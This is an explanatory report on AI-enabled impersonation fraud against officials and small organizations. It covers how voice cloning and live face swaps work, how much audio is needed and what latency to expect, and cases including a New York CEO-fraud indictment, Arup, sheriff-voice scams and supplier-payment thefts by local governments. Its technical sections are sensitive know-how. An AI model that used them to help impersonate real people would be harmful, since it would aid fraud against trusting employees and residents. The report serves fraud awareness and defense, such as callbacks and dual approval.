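# AI impersonation attacks on mid-level officials and small organizations

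## How an AI impersonation attack works

In an AI impersonation attack, a criminal uses AI-generated voice, video or text to pose as a specific real person or office that the target trusts. They usually want a payment, and sometimes a password, a login code or a copy of a passport. The target may be a finance employee at a large company, but the same methods work against a town treasurer, a bookkeeper at a family firm or a grandparent.

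In a hypothetical case, a small town's office consists of a part-time mayor, a clerk and a treasurer. On a Friday afternoon, the treasurer gets a text message signed with the mayor's name, saying that a drainage contractor is threatening to quit the job. Then her phone rings and displays the mayor's number. The caller sounds like the mayor, whose voice she has heard at every council meeting for six years. The caller says that the contractor needs a $48,000 deposit today, that the bank details are in her email, and that the council should not hear about it until he can explain on Monday. She wires the money. The mayor never made the call, and someone had cloned his voice from the meeting recordings on the town's website.

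The treasurer is a mid-level official, meaning a public employee or local office holder, such as a clerk, sheriff or small-town mayor, who has authority but no personal security staff. Her town is a small organization, which is a business, charity or public body with no dedicated security staff. She heard a voice clone, synthetic speech that software builds from a recording of a particular person to imitate them. The call was vishing, or phishing by voice call. On a video call, the criminal would also have needed deepfake video, in which AI puts one person's face or likeness on another's performance.

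Two office practices, the callback and dual approval, might have stopped the payment. In a callback, the employee ends the contact and calls the supposed requester on a number already on file, never one supplied in the request. Dual approval requires two people to authorize each payment or change of bank details. Families more often face the distress scam, or grandparent scam, in which a caller claims a relative is in danger and demands money at once. Their nearest equivalent safeguard is a code word that relatives agree on in advance and a caller must give to prove identity.

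### The person impersonated and the person deceived

Discussions of "attacks on officials" often fail to distinguish the person impersonated from the person deceived. Here, the mayor unknowingly supplied the voice and the treasurer believed it. A local official can be in either position. Attackers can use a sheriff's online interviews to fake calls to residents about unpaid fines, and the sheriff's own office manager may get a call from a fake county administrator. The two positions also allow different defenses. An elected official cannot easily take public meetings offline, but anyone who receives a request for money can call back to verify it.

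The FBI described both roles in a May 2025 warning. Criminals had been posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, and many of their targets were current or former federal or state officials. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI's follow-up that December, traced the activity to 2023 and added officials' relatives and personal acquaintances to the list of targets. One deception can also help criminals reach new targets. In that campaign, they asked some victims for an authentication code that gave access to the victims' contact lists, and asked others for an introduction to someone they knew.

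### Cloning a voice

A voice clone starts with a recording of the person, such as a council meeting, an interview or a voicemail greeting. Software called a speaker encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes how the person sounds. The compact cloning system in *RSE-TTS* (2026) uses a list of 192 numbers along with some other data. Engineers train the encoder to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker, so it produces more similar lists for clips of one person than for clips of different people. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026), earlier systems needed a large set of recordings and a new round of training for every voice. With embeddings, a model trained once on many speakers can imitate a new person from seconds of audio.

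Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that a voice sounds different depending on mood, health, age and microphone, and that the embedding reflects some of these conditions as well as the speaker, so it is not a vocal fingerprint. The clone therefore resembles the person as they sounded in the recording used to make it. Sun and colleagues note that noise and background conditions can carry over into the generated speech, and that embeddings capture rhythm and emotion poorly.

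For a voicemail or a short scripted call, the criminal can use text to speech. Someone types the words, the system converts them into speech sounds, and a model combines those sounds with the embedding to predict which frequencies should be present at each moment. A vocoder then turns the prediction into audio. Some newer systems instead treat the recording as the start of a sequence and generate what would plausibly follow, much as a language model continues a text. Both methods produce audio of the mayor's voice saying things the mayor never said. The fastest systems generate speech in close to real time, so a language model that writes the replies could keep up a conversation without a human speaker.

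Voice conversion starts with a live speaker. In *X-VC*, Chen (2026) defines it as changing an utterance into the voice of a target speaker who is new to the system, while keeping the words. The software separates the impostor's words from their voice, then rebuilds the speech using the target's embedding, a numerical representation of the target's voice. Converting speech during a call is harder than converting a recording because the software has to process fragments of a sentence before the rest has arrived.

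That difficulty has shrunk. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) waits for 160 milliseconds of speech and takes about 52 more to convert it, a total delay of roughly a fifth of a second, on a single core of a server processor. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports converting one second of speech in about 0.06 seconds, also without a graphics card. A listener could mistake delays of that size for a poor connection. Voice conversion handles accents less well. Sun and colleagues describe systems that transfer the tone of a voice and its average melody but do not reliably change the speaker's accent, so an impostor with the wrong accent may still have it after conversion.

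Commercial services may check whether the person whose voice a customer wants to clone has agreed, or they may add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can later detect. Software that a criminal runs privately doesn't have to include either safeguard.

### How many seconds of speech

Public warnings often put the amount of audio a criminal needs to clone a voice at three seconds. Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials* puts it at "as little as a few seconds". Some systems can work with that little audio, but these figures are misleading as a guide to what makes a good clone.

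*Alania-2* (2026) presents a Turkish-language cloning system that accepts recordings of 3 to 30 seconds, though its developers recommend 20 to 30. They measured speaker similarity, a score with a maximum of 1 that compares the embedding of the clone with that of the real person. The score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30. Similarity rose more in *RSE-TTS*, from an average of 0.378 across 30 speakers with about 3 seconds of audio to 0.569 with 24. The lower figure overstates what 3 seconds of audio can achieve, because the researchers took the 192-number list from the full 24-second recording in every condition.

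With other systems, longer recordings stop helping sooner. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found negligible gains beyond 4 seconds and a sharp drop below 2. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), human ratings of similarity on a five-point scale averaged 3.87 for a 2-second recording, 4.02 for 6 seconds and 4.03 for 8. The difference is small, given a margin of error of about 0.1 on each figure.

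These scores come from different encoders and test recordings, so they cannot be used to rank the systems or to set a single threshold, but they do place the useful amount of speech somewhere between about 4 and 30 seconds.

The recording's quality matters as well as its length. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech made the *Alania-2* system skip between 29 and 49% of the words, and recordings of a minute or more made its output break down. The minimum length hardly matters for an official whose meetings are online, but it matters more for a private person whose only public audio is a voicemail greeting.

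### Replacing a face on a live call

In live face replacement, a camera films the impostor while software finds the face in each frame and generates a new one with the target's features but the impostor's expression, head position and lighting. The software blends the new face into the picture and passes the result to the video-call program as if it came from an ordinary webcam. Firc, Drtil and colleagues write in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) that one public photograph and a consumer graphics card are enough to run such a system.

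A face swap is meant to change only facial identity and leave everything else in the video alone (Luo, Liang and colleagues, *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, 2026). The impostor's build and room stay in the picture, and the voice has to be converted separately at the same time. It therefore helps if the impostor already resembles the target. Firc and colleagues matched the two by gender and ethnic group because mismatches in these most reliably spoil the effect.

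Live swaps also flicker, show errors at the edge of the face, drift from the likeness when the head turns far, and have trouble when something passes in front of the face. In 108 recorded sessions with six volunteers, Firc and colleagues found that people using a swap took a median of one second longer to complete a requested gesture. That figure includes the computer's processing time and would differ on other equipment.

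*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes live deepfakes as still inferior to those processed after filming. The gap is narrowing, though. A system that Luo and colleagues built in 2026 runs at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes, long enough for a brief meeting.

### The older fraud underneath

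To steal money with this technology, criminals rely on business email compromise, a fraud in which someone posing as an executive, supplier or lawyer gets an employee to send a payment. In the classic version, the criminal breaks into a real mailbox, or closely imitates one, and sends an invoice with new bank details. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes targets from small local businesses to large corporations. It counts about 305,000 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, with $55.5 billion in exposed losses, which include attempted theft.

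Cheap voice cloning did not exist for much of that decade, so the fraud did not need it. Criminals now often add phone or video to the email, though the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly summary from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, notes that "not all are AI-enabled". If an employee doubts an email and wants to hear the boss confirm it, the criminal can now use a cloned voice to supply that confirmation.

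### The fraud step by step

The criminal first researches who can send money, whose instructions that person follows, and what payment would seem normal that week. Much of this is available on staff pages, in council minutes and on social media, which a language model can read and sort far faster than a person. The model can't find facts that nobody has published, such as the amount of an outstanding invoice. To get those, the criminal still needs a hijacked mailbox or an employee who discloses them.

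The criminal then contacts the target, often from a false number. The calling side supplies the number that appears on a phone's display, and for decades networks passed it along without checking it. Faking this number is called caller-number spoofing, and it doesn't require AI. US rules now require phone companies to authenticate caller numbers, but the check depends on companies doing it properly. Biometric Update reports that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, fined a provider $1 million for breaking those rules over 2024 robocalls that used a cloned voice of President Joe Biden. Even an authentic number doesn't prove who is speaking. Spoofing changes only what the recipient sees, so someone who hangs up and dials the mayor's number reaches the mayor, unless the criminal has also taken over the line.

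Attackers can use messaging apps to bypass the phone network. In the campaign against officials and their contacts, the FBI found that criminals usually opened with a text message and asked almost immediately to continue on an encrypted app. Account holders on these apps choose their own name and photograph, and an employer's email filters can't check the messages. Switching to an app can also make the target suspicious. Biometric Update reports that an employee of LastPass, a password-manager company, ignored WhatsApp calls, texts and a voicemail in the cloned voice of its chief executive, partly because the company did not normally do business on WhatsApp.

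The attacker then pressures the victim. A deadline leaves no time for a callback, and a request for secrecy keeps the victim from consulting a colleague who might object, which is why the treasurer in the invented example acted alone. The pressure doesn't always sound like an emergency. The FBI describes impostors who chatted about policy, offered a meeting with the president or told the victim that a company was considering them for its board. AI makes these scripts easier to write and lets one person run many conversations at once, and a familiar voice makes them more believable. The scripts still appeal to authority, fear or vanity, as they did before AI.

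AI changes little about the payment itself. The treasurer has the authority to send a wire, logs in with her own password and confirms the amount. The bank receives a valid instruction from its customer, so the criminal does not need to defeat the bank's security. Because the payment still goes through the usual process, a rule such as dual approval can work however good the imitation is, since it requires a second person to approve the wire even if the first was fooled.

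Last, the criminals have to move the money before anyone notices it is missing. The FBI reports that the money often passed through banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong in 2023, and that the use of payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges is growing. AI helps little with this step, because the criminals still need accounts in someone's name. Some of the account owners are scam victims themselves. In March 2025, according to the FBI, a home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions from a fake title company and wired more than $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account had fallen for a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

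The FBI's recovery team had that account frozen. A month later, another business email compromise led a city government office in Oregon to wire more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognized the problem and queried the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it. In 2025, the team attempted freezes in 3,900 cases and stopped 58% of the money. That rate excludes thefts that victims noticed or reported too late for the team to attempt a freeze.

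## Cases against employees who can move company money

One of the most detailed public accounts of AI impersonation attacks on companies comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed on November 5, 2026. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of helping to steal more than $129 million by posing as chief executives and outside lawyers. The US Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that authorities arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September. The US has asked for their extradition. No court has tested the allegations, and Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges.

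### The scheme that prosecutors describe

The attacks allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, an ABC story reprinted by the radio station KJLH. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* reports that the conspirators first chose which employees to approach, often people in accounting departments. US Attorney Jamie McDonald said "corporate executives" were deceived, while Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, describes the targets as lower-level employees. Either way, the conspirators needed someone who could send a large payment or get one sent.

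The employee would receive an email, seemingly from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The conspirators then called by phone or video, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyer, also an impostor, told the employee to wire the money.

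*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes a message that an employee of a large New York investment firm received in October 2024, which appeared to come from the chief executive. It began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on," and said the companies involved required a nondisclosure agreement. The employee contacted a supposed lawyer and authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped. Edelson mentions no call from the false chief executive, so a written message and a false lawyer may have been enough to get the employee's approval. In other attempts, the conspirators sent their first messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign, which many employees associate with contracts.

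Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers himself. Prosecutors say he used a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which helped him pass as a real attorney. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a summary of the press release, adds that the script included language to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues.

The money went to accounts in at least nine countries, including the United States, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China. The conspirators then converted it into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit mainly of this laundering. Hazan, whom a New York court convicted of conspiracy to commit bank fraud in 2008, allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If the boast was true, most of that money came from outside this scheme.

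### Who lost money

Prosecutors list the losses of six victims, which they identify only by industry and location.

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

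These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The press release does not say who lost the other $97 million or whether anyone has recovered any of the money.

Three of the six are financial companies, which routinely handle payments, so the fraud did not depend on victims being new to large transfers, but it did depend on a believable story. An employee at a bank or a hospital system can believe that the chief executive is negotiating a secret deal worth several million dollars, but a bookkeeper at a ten-person plumbing firm probably would not. Criminals who use this story therefore have a reason to choose larger companies, and would need a different story, such as an overdue invoice, for a small firm.

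Most attempts seem to have failed. According to the indictment, as reported by ABC News, the men targeted thousands of companies. The six listed losses average about $5.3 million, and if the other victims lost similar amounts, there would be about 18 more. Even if the others lost only $1 million each, about a hundred companies would have paid in total, which is a small share of thousands. However, "targeted" may include companies that never answered the first email.

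### The false lawyer and the demand for secrecy

Heaton, who writes for a British consultancy that sells advice on payment rules, argues that the lawyer mattered more than the deepfake. He says a lawyer looks like an independent authority, so the employee believes that professionals have already checked the deal. The lawyer also gives the employee a reason to bypass the company's own checks, by saying that the deal is confidential and that the colleague who would normally approve the payment must not hear of it.

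Heaton has a commercial interest in this argument, but it fits the alleged facts well. The script's language about colleagues is hard to explain unless the conspirators saw those colleagues as a threat. Secrecy is also a clever demand to make of a finance employee because it is often legitimate. Companies negotiating an acquisition do restrict who knows about it and ask people to sign nondisclosure agreements. The demand becomes suspicious when it means hiding a payment from the person whose job is to approve it, which a real chief executive has no need to do.

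An employee may have heard the chief executive speak many times but has probably never heard the outside lawyer, so an ordinary actor can play the lawyer without imitating a familiar voice. The fake chief executive can then keep the first call short and leave the long conversation about bank details to the fake lawyer.

The employee is also the one who contacts the lawyer, which can feel like a verification callback. But if the false chief executive supplied the lawyer's contact details, the employee has only reached a second member of the same group.

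### How firmly the case establishes the use of AI

The press release says the men used "super intelligence", or "SI", and doesn't use the term "artificial intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Nothing in the alleged scheme would require such a system, and news organizations have generally called the technology AI. Bot Mutiny notes that the release doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked.

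The accounts also leave some doubt about which impostors used AI. Greig writes that the conspirators used it to look and sound like the lawyers as well as the chief executives, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the release includes the same claim. ABC News opens with that claim too, but its step-by-step account mentions AI only in the calls from the false chief executive. Soall's handwritten script suggests that a person was speaking on the lawyer calls, but he could have been using either live voice conversion or his own voice.

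A trial might not establish whether AI produced the voice. Each man faces seven counts covering wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy, none of which requires the use of AI. Prosecutors could prove that someone posed as a real executive to obtain a wire transfer without proving how he produced the voice. A recording of a call, or cloning software and voice samples on a defendant's computer, would be stronger evidence of AI use, but the public reports mention neither.

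If the allegations hold up, it is reasonable to treat the case as good evidence of how the deception was organized, but as weaker evidence of what AI contributed. A false lawyer and a confidential deal could have fooled some of these employees by email and telephone, without a cloned voice.

### Arup and the Singapore finance director

An earlier case in Hong Kong shows more clearly what AI can add. In early 2024, an employee at the local office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected phishing. The criminals then invited him to a video conference with what looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. This overcame his doubts, and he made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (about US$25 million). He discovered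 the fraud when he later checked with head office.

Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, so the use of AI is better established here than in the New York case. Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from existing video, which is technically easier than a live face swap because the false colleagues did not have to hold a real conversation. The written message alone had failed to convince the employee, and the payments came only after the video call. The call is the most likely reason for the change of mind, although nobody can test what would have happened without it.

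Criminals used much the same approach in Singapore in March 2025. Someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom meeting about a supposed restructuring. Deepfake versions of the chief executive and other senior staff appeared on the call. The finance director sent about US$499,000, then became suspicious when the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million. She reported the fraud within days of the transfer, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money.

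In both cases, the other faces on the call helped persuade the victim, so the criminals didn't need an outside lawyer. An employee who might question one executive's odd request is less likely to do so when several senior people appear to accept it. The criminals in both cases also chose business that a company might plausibly keep quiet, as the New York conspirators allegedly did with their confidential deals.

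The evidence is thinner for a 2026 fraud against an Italian private bank. Published accounts give a figure of about €95 million, far above any single loss listed in the New York case, but they differ on whether the criminals relied on calls or messages. If they used written messages, the case may not have involved a cloned voice, so it is a poor basis for claims about deepfakes until someone establishes how the criminals persuaded the bank's staff.

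### Which cases become public

Cases like these are a biased sample of the fraud. Prosecutors and journalists have more reason to pursue a theft of $5 million than one of $5,000, and a company that loses a small sum may tell only its bank. Heaton cites UK Finance, the British banking trade body, which put losses to all reported chief executive fraud at £3.3 million for the first half of 2026. The British company in the indictment allegedly lost more than twice that amount, which shows how much larger a famous case can be than an ordinary one, although the periods may not match and the trade body may count cases differently.

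This bias makes the cases a poor guide to small organizations. None of the victims here is known to have had fewer than 250 employees, a common upper limit for a small or medium-sized business. Arup had thousands, and the New York prosecutors did not publish the sizes of the six victims in their case. Case reports cannot show whether small firms are absent because criminals prefer larger targets, as the story of a secret deal would suggest, or because small firms' losses rarely reach a courtroom or a newspaper.

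Companies also have a motive to blame AI, because the employee who sent the money and the managers who designed the payment process look less careless if they were fooled by a flawless deepfake than by a badly written email. Security vendors also benefit from the more alarming version. Few victims release a recording that would let outsiders check. AI use may also go unreported, since an employee who never suspected a cloned voice would report the call as an ordinary impersonation.

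## Cases involving local officials and public bodies

State auditors publish what towns and school districts lose to fraud, so modest losses are better documented for public bodies than for private companies. Criminals use an officer's voice to frighten residents, send officials messages that seem to come from more senior officials, and pose as a city department or one of its suppliers to collect payments. Cloned voices feature mainly in the first two schemes. The largest documented losses come from false supplier details, which criminals can provide without AI.

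### Calls in a deputy's voice

In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in what sounded like the voice of Steve Moser, who works for the county sheriff. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes the voicemail as one of a growing number of calls that threaten people with arrest over a warrant or missed jury duty. Sheriff Chris Blackmon told News 6, a Florida television station, that the scammers had cloned Moser's voice and used his photograph.

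Reports conflict on Moser's rank. Cole calls him the sheriff but quotes Blackmon under the same title in the same article, and the Florida Sheriffs Association's directory page *Sheriff Chris Blackmon* lists Blackmon as sheriff of Osceola County. The URL of the News 6 story Cole links to refers to a captain's voice, while Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, writes of "a real deputy". Moser was almost certainly a captain, which makes him a mid-level official whose voice few residents would know.

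The sheriff is the only source for the claim that the scammers used AI, and Cole's article mentions no forensic analysis of the voicemail. Moser's colleagues know how he speaks, so they are well placed to judge whether a voice sounds like his, but a listener can't reliably tell a clone from a good human mimic.

In Rutherford County, Tennessee, a similar call cost a resident $7,500. NewsChannel 5's *Rutherford County Sheriff's Office warns of AI bitcoin scam* describes a caller who posed as Captain Will Holton, made the sheriff's dispatch number appear on her phone, and told her there was a warrant against her for missing jury duty. She withdrew the money and used a QR code from the caller to put it into a bitcoin account. Then she went to the sheriff's office to speak to Holton, who knew nothing about the call. The station states as fact that AI mimicked Holton's voice but gives no evidence,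 such as a recording, and the victim could compare the two voices only from memory.

The evidence for a case in Wake County, North Carolina, is a little stronger because a recording exists. In *Scammers clone Wake County deputy's voice in sophisticated phone scam* (Wilson, 2025), a woman shares a voicemail from a caller who used a former deputy's name, knew her name, and asked her to call back about "urgent legal matters". Sergeant Kurt Steinberger confirmed that the voice sounded like the former deputy. He also said scammers had been phoning the office to record deputies giving their names and ranks, for use in later calls.

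A scammer could replay a recording like that without any AI. But a replayed clip would not contain the new target's name, so cloning or mimicry is more likely if this caller said that name in the same voice. The woman exposed the fraud by ignoring the number in the voicemail and calling the sheriff's office directly.

The Fredericksburg Free Press' *Orange County sheriff warns of high-tech impersonation scam* (2025) reports that criminals in Orange County, Virginia, used "voice-spoofing technology" to pose as deputies and as Major M. LaCasse. That phrase is the only evidence that the scam involved AI. It probably means a voice clone, but people also use "spoofing" for false caller numbers.

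Many scammers who impersonate deputies don't use a cloned voice. Zimmermann (2026), in *Ozaukee County Sheriff Being Spoofed in Scam Attempts*, jokes that the real Deputy Zilke's "voice hasn't changed", which implies that the impostor in that Wisconsin county sounded like someone else. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida warned of callers who claimed to be its assistant chief deputy, Paul Carey, and left a number unconnected with the office. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida woman loses $34K in bogus law enforcement phone scam, officials say* describes an Osceola County woman who lost $34,000 to a false officer. The scam combined a spoofed caller number with a demand for payment, which together can frighten someone even without a familiar voice.

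The older scam is also very common. One sheriff's office in Georgia receives 20 to 30 reports a day of callers posing as deputies (Sheffield, 2026, *Houston County sheriff warns of scammers posing as deputies*). Some of the callers are in prison. In October 2026, the sheriff's office in Volusia County, Florida, announced the arrest of a Georgia woman over a $15,000 impersonation scam that it linked to inmates in Georgia prisons (Lindsay, 2026, *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam*).

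A clone may add little to such a call, because most residents have never heard the captain and can't compare the voices, unlike a treasurer who has heard the mayor speak for six years. The threat of arrest and the sheriff's number on the display probably persuade residents more than the voice does. A scammer might still use a clone to hide his own voice or sound local, but a generic synthetic voice could do that too. The likeness matters most if the target knows the officer or looks up a video of him before paying.

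### The Pikesville recording

The case with the best evidence of AI use involved no payment. In January 2024, a recording spread online that seemed to capture Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, making racist and antisemitic remarks about students and staff. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. In April, county police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They accused him of making the recording in retaliation after Eiswert began looking into his handling of school money.

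Police had evidence beyond the sound of the voice. A forensic analyst working with the FBI found traces of AI-generated content that a person had later edited, and a second analyst, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. Investigators also connected Darien to the email account that first sent out the audio. In 2025, he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, which meant he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The forensic findings were never tested at trial, but they are still much stronger evidence than a colleague recognizing a voice on a voicemail.

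Callbacks and dual approval would not have protected Eiswert, because the recording contained no request for listeners to verify or payment for them to delay. Many had passed it on before anyone examined it. The alleged forger was a colleague with a grievance, who would have had easy access to the principal's voice.

### Messages that pose as senior officials

Criminals who impersonate a deputy target residents, but those in a campaign the FBI described in May 2025 used the names and voices of senior officials to reach other officials. According to the FBI, the activity began that April, and the impostors first built rapport with a target, then tried to get into the target's personal accounts, sometimes by sending a malicious link that appeared to open a new messaging platform. From a stolen account, they could write to the owner's colleagues and friends, who had good reason to trust the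 sender.

The FBI's December notice gave a wider list of people the criminals had impersonated, including senior state officials, White House and Cabinet officials, and members of Congress. Some of the impostors asked their targets to wire money to an overseas bank.

Both notices state that AI generated the voice messages, but neither explains how the FBI established this or gives the number of victims or the amount they lost. The notices define vishing as the use of voice memos. A cloned voice is better suited to a memo than to a live call because the criminal can generate the message in advance, discard bad versions and avoid answering questions.

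The title of Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* overstates the evidence. The FBI's December notice lists more kinds of officials and more pretexts, but that could reflect seven more months of investigation just as easily as more sophisticated attacks.

The best-known messages of this kind imitated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. FlaglerLive's *The Marco Rubio Deep Fake Is Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that several people received voice messages that sounded like him. According to a State Department cable from July 2025, an impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department said the voice was AI-generated, and officials told reporters that the attempts had failed. The claim that AI was used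 is credible, but the department's account is the only public evidence for it.

A voice clone makes more sense here than in the sheriff's calls. Governors and foreign ministers have heard Rubio speak, and a criminal could easily find clean audio in his many speeches and interviews.

The FBI's notices about the campaign name no victims, so it is unclear from them whether the messages reached county administrators or small-town mayors. The impostors asked some targets for introductions, so they could use local officials to reach someone more senior. This is a reason to expect attacks on local officials, but it doesn't show that any have happened.

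### Invoices from a false planning department

Criminals can also pose as a public office without imitating anyone's voice. In March 2026, the FBI's *Criminals Impersonating City and County Officials in Phishing Emails* warned people who had applied for land-use permits about false invoices sent by email. The emails give the correct property address and case number, name a real official, and attach an itemized bill. They ask for payment by wire transfer, payment app or cryptocurrency, and threaten delays if the applicant does not pay at once.

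Planning Magazine's *Fraud Alert* describes one such email. Rochon Corporation, a contractor, had bid to install a digital sign at a Minneapolis middle school. In September 2025, someone posing as Ben Carrier, a real city planner, emailed the company to say that the city was recommending approval of its sign variance, and attached an invoice for $4,800. Rochon's staff noticed that the message came from a commercial email domain. The fee was also unusually high, and the city takes such payments by card, in person or over the phone.

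The City of Minneapolis's *Phishing campaign about permits hits Minneapolis* (2026) reports at least 15 of these phishing emails over the previous year and says that planning officials knew of no one who had paid. A business in Oskaloosa, Iowa, did wire money for a supposed rezoning fee. It discovered the fraud only when it called the planning department to ask why it had received a second invoice.

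The emails tell applicants to correspond only by email, which the FBI says is meant to deter them from calling the city to check the fee. Rochon's message said this was required for "accountability, transparency, and ease of auditing." The false lawyer in the New York case allegedly used confidentiality to deter checks too.

AI use in the permit fraud is an assumption. The FBI's notice does not mention AI, and Planning Magazine reports that many planners suspect it but cannot prove it. Emails in Miami give their suspicion some basis. Early in 2025, the city's planning department learned of about a dozen clumsy ones. Later emails were better written and included the names of real officials and details that seemed to come from the city's website. A language model could explain the improvement, but so could a criminal who copied genuine notices and learned from the first attempts.

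Joseph Avanzato of the cybersecurity company Varonis told the magazine it was "no coincidence" that phishing had increased as people adopted generative AI. Varonis sells protection against phishing, and the correlation does not show whether a person or AI wrote a particular invoice.

### Supplier payments sent to the wrong account

The planning emails are meant to get a few thousand dollars from an applicant. Criminals can take far more from the public body itself through business email compromise, in which they pose as one of its suppliers and ask the finance office to change the bank details on file. When the next bill comes due, an employee sends the expected payment for a real debt to the wrong account. The criminals don't have to propose a secret deal, and often don't have to create urgency.

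Ohio has some of the most detailed figures. *Cybercrime steals more from local governments than employee fraud, says Ohio auditor* (Kasler, 2026) reports that the state auditor, Keith Faber, logged more than 150 cybercrime incidents at local governments over three years, with losses of up to $1.9 million each. That count includes ransomware and attempts that staff caught in time. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio governments paid cybercriminals more than $4 million in fraud wave* uses the auditor's records to identify 15 public bodies in northeast Ohio that had sent payments to criminals since 2023. Six of them account for about $3.5 million of the total.

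Auditors in Louisiana found similar losses. The Louisiana Legislative Auditor reports that St. Charles Parish paid $1,264,603 to a criminal's account after someone hacked a supplier, and that the parish has recovered $360,180. KATC's *Audit finds Savoy Medical staff wired more than $225,000 to scammer* describes a theft from a unit of the small town of Mamou that also involved a hacked supplier. The unit noticed the theft when it learned that the real supplier had not been paid. St. Mary Now's *Cyberattacks hit two parishes, divert $1.3M in public funds* also reports a smaller theft of federal relief money from St. Helena Parish.

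| Public body | Payment to criminals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| St. Charles Parish, Louisiana | $1,264,603 | Louisiana Legislative Auditor |
| Parma Heights, Ohio | nearly $974,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
| Mansfield, Ohio | $748,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
| Orange City School District, Ohio | nearly $620,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
| Lake County, Ohio | more than $466,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
| Greater Cleveland Regional Transit Authority, Ohio | almost $465,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
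| Village of Greenwich, Ohio | more than $269,000 | News 5 Cleveland |
| Savoy Medical Management, Mamou, Louisiana | $226,330 | KATC |
| St. Helena Parish, Louisiana | $48,348 | St. Mary Now |

Greenwich has fewer than 2,000 residents, so it lost more than $130 per resident. Large cities fall for the same trick. Baltimore sent about $1.5 million in two payments to a scammer posing as a supplier, according to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025). The scammer's bank became suspicious and called the city's bank, which alerted the finance department. Baltimore recovered the smaller payment, about $721,000.

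The public radio station KRVS (2025) reports that the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, planned to start properly confirming changes to account information after an audit described a fraud at the office.

None of these thefts required AI. Governments in Washington State have reported losing more than $37 million to this kind of fraud since 2016, including gift cards that employees bought for impostors, according to *Help safeguard your government’s credit cards with these Fraud Awareness Week tips* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2026). The auditors' findings concern the missing checks rather than who or what wrote the messages, though some criminals may now use a language model to write their emails.

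The St. Helena Parish case most closely resembles a voice-cloning attack. Parish staff received an email from someone posing as a supplier and then a follow-up phone call, which may have reassured them much as the video call reassured the Arup employee. Any confident caller could have done this without a cloned voice, unless the staff knew the real supplier's voice.

The auditors' figures do not always match those given by local officials. After the West Geauga school district in Ohio paid a fake supplier in late 2024, its treasurer, Karen Pavlat, told News 5 Cleveland that the district had lost $27,500, while the Ohio Auditor of State puts the loss at $41,500. They also disagree about the cause. Pavlat said that the district had protective policies and that someone failed to make a verification call. The auditor found that the treasurer had not adopted cybersecurity policies or trained employees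 to recognize such schemes.

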